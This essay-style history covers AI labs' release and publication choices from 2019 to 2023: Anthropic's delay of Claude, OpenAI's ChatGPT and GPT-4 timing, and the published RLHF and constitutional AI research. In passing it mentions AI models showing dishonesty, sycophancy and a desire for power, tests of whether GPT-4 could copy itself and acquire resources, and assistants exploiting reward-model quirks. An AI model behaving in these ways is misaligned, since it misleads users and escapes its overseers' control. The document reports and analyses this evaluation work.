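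The release gives some evidence about which aim mattered more. When Anthropic explained why it had started to deploy Claude, it cited the smaller gap with public models and didn't claim to have passed a test or solved a problem. Anthropic also wrote in that statement that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and it listed flaws that researchers had already seen in AI models, including dishonesty, sycophancy and a stated desire for power. The gap would matter to a lab that feared acceleration, because a model no better than what people already have puts less pressure on rivals to catch up, but a lab waiting only for Claude to pass its tests would have had little reason to mention it. This is the best support for Anthropic's account, although it relies on the company's own statement, made six days before it opened Claude to customers.

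Another possibility is that Anthropic didn't realise what it was giving up. In the summer of 2022 no chatbot had spread as fast as ChatGPT later did, and a research lab might reasonably have thought that a public release would bring in little money. If so, the size of the sacrifice became clear only in retrospect. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the fear of a race. Staff who thought that Claude would attract little attention had no reason to fear that it would make other labs hurry. If they believed a launch could change the behaviour of OpenAI and Google, they must also have expected it to do Anthropic some good, and the stronger their fear was, the more they knowingly gave up.

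Fear of accelerating AI development was probably one of Anthropic's motives for keeping Claude private before November 2022, and practical limits probably had more to do with the timing of its release after that. The evidence doesn't support a more exact division between the two.

### What the delay cost

According to NDTV, Amodei told Kamath that the decision was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI as a result. He gave no figure in the remarks NDTV quotes. ChatGPT became the chatbot most people knew, and many of them were already in the habit of using ChatGPT when Claude was released.

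The delay accounts for all of that lead only if Claude would have done in 2022 roughly what ChatGPT did a few months later.

Anthropic had only about 50 people in the summer of 2022, and a popular launch might have overwhelmed it. OpenAI had been selling access to its models since before Anthropic existed. A more modest estimate is that by keeping Claude private, Anthropic lost a chance at the lead and some months of revenue and learning from users.

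The loss didn't cripple Anthropic, which raised $450 million two months after Claude's launch. Singh describes how the company built Claude into tools people already used, such as Notion, so that they could get help with a task without having to choose a chatbot. Financial Express reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Going second in the consumer market may have pushed Anthropic towards business customers, who proved lucrative, though nobody planned this in 2022.

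### The delay as a costly signal

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner used the delay as an example in *Decoding Intentions*, a study of how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say. They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The study is about costly signals, which CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* defines as pledges or actions for which someone will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if they back down. Anyone can claim to care about safety, so the claim is more convincing when a company gives something up to support it.

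The full report sorts costly signals into four kinds, according to when the sender pays and whether the sender can get the money back:

- Tying hands: a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test models before release.
- Sunk costs: a price paid at the outset whatever happens next, such as building a large testing facility.
- Installment costs: a price that falls due over time, such as submitting to continued verification.
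- Reducible costs: a price paid at the outset that later benefits can offset, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret, which may also turn out to be better products.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the Claude delay under installment costs. Anthropic gave up future revenue by holding Claude back until another company had released a comparable product. They took this as a sign that Anthropic would not join in the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. They contrasted the delay with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a long public account of that model's risks. They considered the card a costly signal too, but thought the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

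The classification is open to question. If a reputation for restraint later helped Anthropic win business customers, the cost of the delay was partly reducible. The delay also didn't tie Anthropic's hands, since the company had made no public promise in 2022 that releasing Claude would have broken.

A small calculation shows why the price matters so much. Let *C* be the business a lab loses by waiting, *R* the benefit it gets when others believe that it is careful, and *V* the value that it places on slowing the race. A lab that cares about the race will wait if

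$$V + R > C$$

and a lab that doesn't care will wait only if *R* > *C*. Waiting therefore separates the two kinds of lab when *C* is larger than *R* but smaller than *V* + *R*. With *C* = 10, *R* = 4 and *V* = 8, the first lab waits and the second releases. If the product is unfinished and waiting costs only 3, both labs wait, and an observer learns nothing about either. This is why the ordinary explanations for the delay bear directly on the CSET argument. The signal is only as good as the evidence that Anthropic had something valuable to release.

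### Altman's objection

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out. According to the New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023), Sam Altman complained to her that it seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. He told colleagues that he had reprimanded her, and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He wrote that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the report as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand AI developers' intentions.

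Altman reportedly complained that the report was unfair and that a director could harm her own company by writing it. In that account, he didn't dispute that Anthropic had delayed Claude. His complaint about fairness has some force, because the passage on Claude depended on Anthropic's description of its own conduct, and the company had every reason to describe it favorably. His complaint about harm has force too, but it concerns whether Toner should have written the report while on the board. That conflict of interest doesn't make the analysis wrong, and if anything, she had an interest in OpenAI's success.

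In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. She later said directors were already discussing his removal when the dispute over the report arose, so its few paragraphs about Claude should not be treated as the cause.

### A signal that few people noticed

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner saw a weakness in their example, because Anthropic had explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website and hardly anyone noticed. The company may not have meant to send a signal. It described its motto as "show, don't tell", and one of the lessons in CSET's summary is that not all signals are intentional.

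In the summer of 2022 OpenAI had no way of knowing that Anthropic was holding back out of caution, so it could not hold back in response. Announcing the decision would have revealed that Anthropic had a strong chatbot, which could have caused the rush it wanted to avoid. CSET suggests a way around this problem in its summary, where it argues that how a lab reveals a capability, and through which channels, matters as well as whether it does. Anthropic could have shown restraint by talking privately with a rival or a government, without revealing the product to the public. Nothing in the accounts of Singh or NDTV indicates that it tried this.

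When a lab accepts a loss by delaying a release, the delay is better evidence of sincerity if it is obscure than if it is publicized. If nobody is watching, the lab gains no reputation by waiting (*R* is zero), so a lab that doesn't care about the race has no reason to accept even a small loss. Anthropic's delay may therefore help regulators, employees and customers judge the people who ran the company in 2022, provided that Claude was ready enough to sell.

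It is less clear how much the 2022 decision reveals about Anthropic now. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, roughly a hundred times as many as in the summer of the Slack debate. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That structure gives Anthropic legal room to forgo revenue again. Its founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders could not easily stop them.

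After recalling the delay, Singh writes in the introduction to his feature that the founders have told investors there is one decision they are prepared to make again. He doesn't name the decision, and it may not be the one about Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus in detail, had nearly the opposite impression of its tone. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

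## OpenAI's timing of ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic opened Claude to customers. In between, on 30 November 2022, it launched ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. OpenAI has said that it delayed GPT-4 partly because it feared a race. According to later press reports, it rushed ChatGPT out because it had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If both accounts are true, OpenAI delayed GPT-4 partly to avoid the kind of competition that had led it to rush ChatGPT.

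### The seven months before GPT-4's release

Most of what outsiders know about the wait comes from GPT-4's system card, which OpenAI published with its technical report. The model that "finished training" in August had probably only completed pretraining, because OpenAI did the feedback training over the following months. In August, OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts to look for ways to make GPT-4 misbehave. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, law and healthcare. They had access to an early version that could follow instructions but had few safeguards.

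One group of testers, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without human help, and found it ineffective. But the researchers never had the final version, which was better at solving problems, and they couldn't fine-tune the versions they had.

OpenAI retrained the model as testers found faults. In one technique, which resembled constitutional AI, a GPT-4 model used written rules to classify each answer, for instance as a refusal in the right style or as containing forbidden content. OpenAI combined this classification with the reward model's score. By its own measurements, the released GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content.

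OpenAI used data from ChatGPT to train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts. *GPT-4* (2023), OpenAI's page presenting the model, lists feedback from ChatGPT users among the things the company used to improve it. Supporters of iterative deployment would expect this, since the public tried a weaker model and OpenAI applied the lessons to a stronger one.

On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. OpenAI also had judges compare the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and its service for software developers. Without knowing which model wrote which answer, the judges preferred GPT-4's 70.2% of the time. OpenAI made these comparisons after GPT-4's feedback training, so the version it had in the autumn of 2022 was probably less polished. Even so, OpenAI was holding back a much stronger model than the one it launched in November.

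Any company planning to sell GPT-4 would have needed to do much of this work, because customers don't want a chatbot that makes things up or explains how to launder money. The wait by itself is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI feared a race.

### A launch meant to attract little attention

OpenAI told its staff not to describe ChatGPT as a product launch, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an excerpt from an article for the chatbot's third anniversary. Altman announced it in a short Twitter thread, calling it "an early demo of what's possible" and "very much a research release" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

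ChatGPT's launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice it (Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, The Atlantic, November 2023, quoted in Willison, 2023). Some who did know had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days. By January it had an estimated 100 million users, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

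The bets are good evidence of what staff expected, because nobody placed them for the public's benefit. Those employees did not expect the release to change the whole industry. OpenAI could therefore have been sincerely cautious about GPT-4 and still have seen no harm in releasing a chatbot based on an older model.

OpenAI's board did not get to consider whether to release ChatGPT. Two former directors testified about the launch in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from a charity into a business. Helen Toner said the board had not been informed of it, and directors found out on social media, according to the headline of Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in Khaleej Times'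 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Both women testified under oath and their accounts agree, but neither is neutral. Toner lost her board seat after the board tried to remove Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*), but that doesn't make the directors' account of the launch less credible. Their testimony, as the newspapers reported it, covered how OpenAI made the decision but didn't explain why it chose November.

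### Why OpenAI launched in November

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executive team devoted an entire meeting to ChatGPT a few weeks before the launch, according to OODA Loop's summary of his remarks. Some executives doubted that releasing it was right or worth their time. OpenAI was short of chips and saw itself as a company that made tools for developers and businesses. Altman argued for "just trying it".

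Lightcap was in a position to know, but he was speaking for OpenAI about its own famous success. His remarks, as summarised, don't mention a rival, but this means little because an executive would rarely volunteer that his company had acted out of fear of a competitor.

Reuters gave a different explanation in a June 2026 investigation, which Daily Sabah also published as *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. Four unnamed people familiar with the events said that some OpenAI employees had been working on a "super-assistant" while John Schulman, a co-founder, was separately developing a chat interface. At one point OpenAI's leaders considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November, they heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

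Several details make this account believable. Four people told Reuters about the order to hurry, and two weeks from mid-November matches the actual launch date. OpenAI could hardly have shipped a chatbot that fast without most of the parts already in place, which fits what the sources said about earlier projects. The anniversary article that Briefly excerpted also says that Altman hoped "to beat a competitor to market" and that some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product. The excerpt doesn't name the competitor.

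There are also reasons for caution. The four people spoke anonymously, more than three years later, and the published account cites no message or document from November 2022. Reuters was writing about the feud between Altman and Amodei as both companies prepared to sell shares, so an episode in which one provoked the other suited the story. Schulman didn't respond to a request for comment.

The number of separate witnesses is also unclear, because journalists writing about the same company may have talked to the same people. Hao and Warzel's 2023 article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. Willison (2023) noted that it also drew on Hao's research for a book, so that book, *Empire of AI*, can't count as independent confirmation of the article.

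Altman may have been both curious about what people would do with a chatbot and keen to launch before Anthropic, and the anniversary article gives him both motives. Curiosity explains the decision to launch better than it explains the date. Brockman told Forbes in February 2023 that "none of us were that enamored" by ChatGPT, as Willison noted. If its makers were unimpressed and short of chips, they could easily have waited until March. OpenAI may have wanted user feedback in time to improve GPT-4. That would explain a launch before March even if OpenAI had no rival, but not an order to finish in two weeks.

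People outside OpenAI suspected a link to Claude long before Reuters reported one. After Anthropic published its account of the delay in March 2023, one participant in an online discussion wrote that word of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. His best guess was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and found it very impressive. He was only about 30% confident in this, because many other explanations were possible, and he gave no source for the leak.

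That guess differs from the Reuters account, which described rumours but nobody seeing a demonstration. Reuters's sources also said that OpenAI already had its own chat projects before the rumours arrived. The available evidence supports the narrower claim that news of Anthropic's work brought the launch forward. It did so by at most 104 days compared with the March plan, which OpenAI had only considered.

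If the four sources are right, Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private had partly failed to prevent acceleration even before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI didn't need to see Claude or know how good it was. Anthropic's April 2022 paper had already shown that the company could build a chatbot, so the news that mattered in November was probably that a public launch might be close. Some of Anthropic's partners may have been trying Claude by then and could have spread the word, but no published account explains how it spread.

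Amodei says that Anthropic was holding Claude back at the time. If so, Altman was hurrying to beat a launch that Anthropic was trying to avoid.

The hurry may also have made the eventual shock smaller. If OpenAI had waited until March, the first chatbot most people tried might have run on GPT-4 and been much better than the original ChatGPT. Someone who worries about overhang could therefore count the November launch as a modest gain, though someone who worries mainly about the start of the race would think the lost months mattered more.

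### Six months or eight

OpenAI has given two figures for the length of its safety work on GPT-4. An early version of the system card gave eight months, which survives in copies and quotations, including *GPT-4*, a reference page on the website LifeArchitect. The final text gives six months, as did OpenAI's launch-day announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted.

Neither number exactly matches the dates. In the final card, OpenAI wrote that it had been working on GPT-4 and its release plan since early August, a little over seven months before 14 March. Counting both August and March as whole months gives eight. OpenAI also added a footnote to the sentence in the final version, explaining that it had begun some safety work earlier, such as testing versions of the model saved during training.

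The correction changes how long OpenAI said it spent on safety research, risk assessment and improvement, but not how long the public waited, because the model finished training and went on sale on the same dates in either version. Only the date it went on sale mattered to a rival deciding how fast to move.

### What the forecasters predicted

In a short section headed "Acceleration", the system card describes OpenAI's concern that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up AI timelines. OpenAI called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason for the six months of work. A footnote quotes the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, typically when that rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That condition is about a project close to AGI, so it gave OpenAI no guidance on when to launch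 a chatbot.

OpenAI then recruited forecasters to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the risk. It chose them for their track records in forecasting competitions, where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The word "expert" in the card therefore refers to their skill at prediction, not necessarily to any knowledge of AI companies.

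OpenAI asked the forecasters what would happen to "concrete indicators" of acceleration if it changed features of the launch, such as the timing, the communications strategy and the way it sold the model. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. OpenAI named two, delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. It reported no result for the way it sold the model, although that choice largely determines how many people can use the model and how much money it brings in.

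Waiting another six months would have moved the launch to about September 2023. OpenAI launched in March and didn't explain in the card why it had rejected the longer wait. It wrote only that the launch balanced reducing risk against enabling useful applications and learning from deployment. It likely had several reasons. ChatGPT had already set off the race, so a delay would have prevented less than it might have the previous autumn, and a rival could have taken the lead in the meantime. By February, Microsoft was also building OpenAI's technology into Office and Bing under a $10 billion deal, as MIT Technology Review reported, so a long delay could have been awkward for an important partner. These are reasons to accept more acceleration, but they don't show that the forecasters were wrong about it.

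OpenAI wrote that it had learned from "recent deployments" that a quiet publicity strategy can have limited effect, particularly when a release gives people new abilities that are easy to use. It didn't name ChatGPT, but no other launch of the period fits the description as well. Even if OpenAI kept its announcements quiet, users could still show the free chatbot to their friends.

This lesson is sound but incomplete, and it suggests that access matters more than publicity. A lab that wants to avoid attention has to limit who can use the model, as Anthropic did with its small trial among partners. OpenAI could also have concluded that if keeping quiet doesn't work well, it has to rely more on delay, which its forecasters had also predicted would reduce acceleration. Its announcement of GPT-4 wasn't especially quiet either. OpenAI presented the model as its latest milestone and claimed human-level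 performance on various professional and academic tests, which showed rivals roughly how far ahead it was.

In a separate exercise, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's most likely effect on international stability would be greater demand for competitors' products in other countries. It also listed many conditions that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, scientists passing on know-how and existing export control agreements. One company's launch date has little influence over most of these. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

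OpenAI published neither the forecasters' questions nor their probabilities. Without them, nobody outside the company can judge several things that would decide how much the exercise is worth:

- The size of the effects. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the forecasters saw an 80% chance of a rival releasing a comparable model within a year of a March launch. If six more months of delay cut that to 75%, OpenAI gave up very little by going ahead. If it cut the chance to 30%, the March launch is much harder to defend. OpenAI's statement that delay would "reduce acceleration" is true in both cases.
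- The date of the forecasts. Forecasters who answered before ChatGPT's launch were predicting how a fairly calm industry would react to GPT-4. Those who answered in February 2023 were predicting the effect of one more release in a race that had already begun.
- The indicators. They might have included rivals' release dates, investment or the time that other labs spent on testing. A delay could improve one of these and leave the others alone.
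- The influence of the forecasts on the launch. OpenAI wrote that concern about acceleration contributed to its six months of work, but it didn't identify any decision that it changed because of what the forecasters told it.

The forecasts were conditional on the launch date, so publishing them would have let readers check only the predictions for March, when OpenAI launched. Nobody can score a prediction about what would have happened had it waited until September. But if the forecasters had accurately predicted how rivals would respond to the March launch, their estimate of what a longer delay would have achieved would deserve more trust.

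## Which feedback-training methods, data and code were published

OpenAI did not publish its forecasters' answers, but by then both it and Anthropic had published a great deal about feedback training. Between 2017 and 2022 the two labs described almost every step of turning a pretrained model into an assistant and released some of their human judgements. They withheld the weights of their best models and nearly all of their large-scale training code.

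### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI first held back a language model in 2019, before it had published any work on feedback training for language. The model, GPT-2, came in four sizes, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion. OpenAI released the smallest in February and the others over the following nine months, an approach known as staged release.

OpenAI explained its staged release of GPT-2 in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), while the release was still under way. Larger models tended to write coherent text more reliably, and OpenAI feared that people would misuse them. By releasing one size at a time, it had time to analyse the risks and could use what it learned from a small model to decide about a larger one. Meanwhile, it formed partnerships, monitored how people used GPT-2 and worked on ways to detect machine-written text.

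OpenAI also noticed similar caution elsewhere. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in steps, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. OpenAI didn't claim to have caused this. Still, these cases suggest that restraint, as well as haste, could spread between labs, at least while language models earned hardly any money.

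Staged release depends on keeping the later stages secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. It estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

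In March 2025, OpenAI attributed this caution to its earlier belief in a sudden jump to AGI. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected that none of it had depended on that belief. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each step, which he considered fully consistent with its later policy of iterative deployment. He accepted that releasing everything at once would probably have turned out fine, but he didn't think this made the caution excessive given what people knew in 2019.

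OpenAI's 2019 explanation supports Brundage. OpenAI gave misuse as the reason, and using a small model to learn about a larger one is very close to iterative deployment. The disagreement matters because GPT-2 is the example people cite when they argue that labs worry too much. Brundage feared that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

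### What OpenAI's papers taught other labs

OpenAI and DeepMind published the original feedback-training method in 2017, and within weeks OpenAI released RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the code. Neither company then had a product that depended on the method.

Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's text to the original's 86% of the time. Summarising was harder. With 60,000 comparisons, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article and skip the irrelevant opening. The paid judges preferred its summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences.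 Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some judges were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

The OpenAI researchers reported such failures alongside the full mathematics, which saved other labs from repeating them. Their public code, however, worked only with the 124-million-weight GPT-2 and only for the simpler procedure, in which people make all their judgements before training begins. It left out training on fresh judgements collected along the way, although judges had preferred the model trained that way 71% of the time on one of the two summarisation datasets. OpenAI also released trained versions of the small model and some of the human labels.

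Ziegler and colleagues gave no reason for limiting their release to the small model. OpenAI had released the ordinary 774-million-weight GPT-2 a month earlier, so fear of that model can't explain much of the restriction. Code for a small model is also easier to prepare and run, which makes the restriction weak evidence of caution.

In 2020 a team including Nisan Stiennon and Long Ouyang followed with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. OpenAI released more than 64,000 of the human comparisons behind it, along with versions of the trained models with 1.3 billion weights and the code to run them. It did not release the larger models the team had trained. Researchers at Anthropic, which became a competitor of OpenAI, later acknowledged that these comparisons had helped their work.

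The InstructGPT paper of March 2022 came with no rankings, weights or training code. A rival with a large pretrained model could still learn most of what it needed to begin:

- The recipe, its scale and its cost. OpenAI gave the number of contractors, the number of prompts for each step and the computation for the main training runs.
- A shortcut that failed. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language exercises, which would have spared a rival the expense of hiring people. Contractors compared each result with a GPT-3 that had only imitated written examples. They preferred InstructGPT to it 73% of the time, but the models trained on public exercises only 27% and 30% of the time.
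- A repair that fell short. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model did less to restore the model's test scores than mixing in ordinary pretraining did.
- What customers wanted. Nearly 46% of the prompts in one sample asked the model to generate text and about 12% asked open questions. Only about 8% were chat.

Copying InstructGPT exactly was impossible without the contractors' rankings, but a competitor had no need of an exact copy.

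### What Anthropic's papers taught other labs

Anthropic's first contribution, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021), reported that placing a 4,600-word prompt before the user's question produced assistant-like behaviour in a pretrained model. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, written by two people with little polishing. It made small models worse at other tasks but barely harmed large ones.

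They also compared ways of learning from people. Models that learned from ranked answers did much better than models that only imitated good ones when the task had degrees of quality. There was little difference when an answer was simply right or wrong, such as whether a program passed its tests. They also reduced the number of human judgements needed by first training the reward model on public signs of preference from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. With only 500 comparisons on the final task, this helped models of more than about a billion weights considerably. It was probably the paper's most useful result for a lab that couldn't afford many contractors.

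Askell and colleagues wrote that their comparisons "may also be useful for improving AI capabilities, without regard for safety". They published anyway, because they thought that making AI systems safer would require understanding how and why those systems work. They put the text of the prompt and their instructions to contractors online, and shared their tests through a public collection. The passage predates both ChatGPT and Anthropic's public account of its publication policy, so it shows that the researchers considered the risk of acceleration at the time and accepted it.

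Four months later Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a full assistant. They trained models of seven sizes, up to 52 billion weights, and gathered about 162,000 comparisons. Roughly 118,000 of these were about helpfulness. In the other 44,000 or so, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked its more harmful reply. A rival could learn several things that InstructGPT hadn't covered:

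- It could leave out the imitation stage. Anthropic thought that the only essential steps were collecting comparisons, training a reward model and running reinforcement learning.
- A larger reward model was harder for the assistant to fool. OpenAI's had gone up to 6 billion weights and Anthropic's went up to 52 billion.
- Feedback training made models with fewer than about 10 billion weights worse at standard tests. At 13 and 52 billion weights it made them better when they had no worked examples to follow, and no worse when they did.
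- The work didn't need a large or carefully vetted staff. At one stage about 20 crowdworkers accounted for some 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, and training worked regardless.

Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against giving this result much weight, because many of the writers' questions were easy and few resembled what people would want help with.

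Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the paper and later added the harmlessness ones. Bai and colleagues argued that every lab should do the same, because researchers can't check one another's safety results if each group keeps its data to itself. They expected mistakes to do more harm as systems became more powerful. They disliked the excuse that a dataset contains customers' private information, and proposed that labs keep safety data separate from commercial data from the start. They feared that AI as a whole could become less safe if labs came to protect safety work as a commercial advantage. They also suggested that an independent organisation might one day build a high-quality dataset, so that private companies wouldn't be the only ones deciding how AI should behave.

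They went further and wrote that, although people could use language models for harm, "no such argument can be made for alignment data". That is hard to reconcile with their warning in the same paper that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can reverse the sign of the score and train a harmful one. This had already happened by accident at OpenAI, where a bug in the 2019 project produced a model that wrote fluent text with the most negative sentiment possible.

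Another weakness of the claim is that the data would help anyone who wanted to build a product, since Bai and colleagues reported that feedback training made large models more capable and easier to deploy. In arguing for openness, they discussed privacy, secrecy and misuse but not the possibility of speeding up a race.

Anthropic's constitutional AI paper appeared in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT and while Claude was still private. Bai and colleagues said they wanted to reduce the need for human labels, use AI to help supervise other AI, train an assistant that explained its refusals, and make its goals readable to outsiders.

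"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" argues that publishing tens of thousands of human labels does little to show what a model was trained to do, because nobody can read them all and summarize their combined effect. The paper's 16 written principles take a few minutes to read. Anthropic published the principles, the prompts and some of the models' answers, but not the training code or the weights.

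### How Anthropic sorts its research

In March 2023 Anthropic explained how it decides what to publish. It sorts its projects into three areas:

- Capabilities research aims to make AI systems generally better at any sort of task. Making language models more efficient counts as capabilities research, and so does improving reinforcement learning algorithms.
- Alignment capabilities research develops ways of training systems to be more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable. Anthropic lists RLHF and constitutional AI here.
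- Alignment science examines whether systems are really aligned and how well the training methods work, for example by studying what happens inside a network.

Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research. It compared alignment capabilities to the blue team in a security exercise, which builds the defences, and alignment science to the red team, which looks for holes in them. It acknowledged that some of its honesty work falls between the two, but publication depends on a different distinction, between capabilities and alignment capabilities, and feedback training is very close to that line.

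Anthropic published its April 2022 assistant paper 11 months before its publication rule, so the paper broke no public promise. Under that rule, Anthropic could publish the paper whether it is judged by its subject, since Anthropic names RLHF as alignment capabilities work, or by its aim, since the researchers set out to build a helpful and harmless assistant.

Feedback training improved the larger models on nearly every language test the researchers tried. It also made models already specialised in programming better at it. Judged by these effects, it is hard to describe feedback training as anything other than making systems generally better.

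A reviewer could also judge the paper part by part. Some of it studies reinforcement learning itself, including how far training can go before the assistant starts exploiting quirks in the reward model. It also finds that the score rises roughly in line with the square root of a measure of how far the assistant has moved from its starting point. Such results help engineers run the training well. Anthropic classes improving a reinforcement learning algorithm as capabilities work, and whether these results qualify depends on how strictly the reviewer reads that phrase. Anthropic could have withheld those parts and published the rest.

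The wording of Anthropic's rule favours publication because it defines capabilities research by what the work is "aimed at", and the researchers, who know their aims best, usually want to publish. The word "generally" also allows exceptions in both directions. Anthropic accepts that alignment capabilities work is often "economically valuable", so commercial usefulness alone doesn't keep a result private.

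Anthropic's publication rule doesn't take into account what rivals already know, although its purpose is to avoid speeding up progress. The InstructGPT paper came out a month before Anthropic's April 2022 paper, so rivals would have had the basic method even if Anthropic had held its own paper back. They would have lacked the dataset, the evidence about larger reward models and the finding that they could drop the imitation stage. On this reasoning, the April paper sped up progress fairly little, because the first good paper on a method always has the largest effect.

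Anthropic placed constitutional AI in a category of research that it publishes, but the method is harder to classify than that suggests because Anthropic also counted it as an early contributor to faster AI progress. In the same 2023 statement, Anthropic warned that AI might speed up AI research and make the transition to powerful systems especially swift. It said that the beginnings of this were already visible and gave constitutional AI as one of two examples, since the method had made its researchers less dependent on human feedback.

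The decision may still be right, since a method that lets other labs train less harmful models may be worth some acceleration. But sorting papers by whether they are for safety or for speed can't settle such a case, because it doesn't weigh how much a paper helps safety against how much it speeds up AI development. Outsiders also can't check how Anthropic applies the rule, since they see only the papers it published.

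### OpenAI's change of reasons

In August 2022 OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* that it shared alignment methods because it wanted every AGI developer to use the best techniques available. It also wanted to be open about how well its own techniques worked in practice. If a rival is going to build a powerful system anyway, everyone is better off if the rival knows how to make it behave. This argument holds as long as a method adds more to safety than to the speed of AI development, a balance that is also a problem for Anthropic's rule.

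That November OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a paper. It wrote on a short web page that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with some changes to data collection, such as having human trainers write both sides of practice conversations. Readers could work out much of the rest from the InstructGPT paper, which is one reason a missing paper can matter less than it seems to.

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 disclosed much less. OpenAI said that the model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it had pretrained the model on public and licensed data and then used RLHF. It left out the model's size, further details of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, how it had built the dataset and how it had trained the model. It gave competition and safety as its reasons. A year earlier, it had published many of these details about InstructGPT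 while selling that model to customers.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was a more pressing reason than safety, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. His remark is better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the report, which gave the two reasons together, because a company worried about its reputation would more likely have put safety first.

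Outside researchers noticed the omissions immediately. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticizes the report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand GPT-4's design. Without them, the paper could only guess that the model was a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token.

The report still taught rivals something important, which was that very large training runs are predictable. A language model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text. OpenAI trained a series of small models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted their losses to a curve:

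$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

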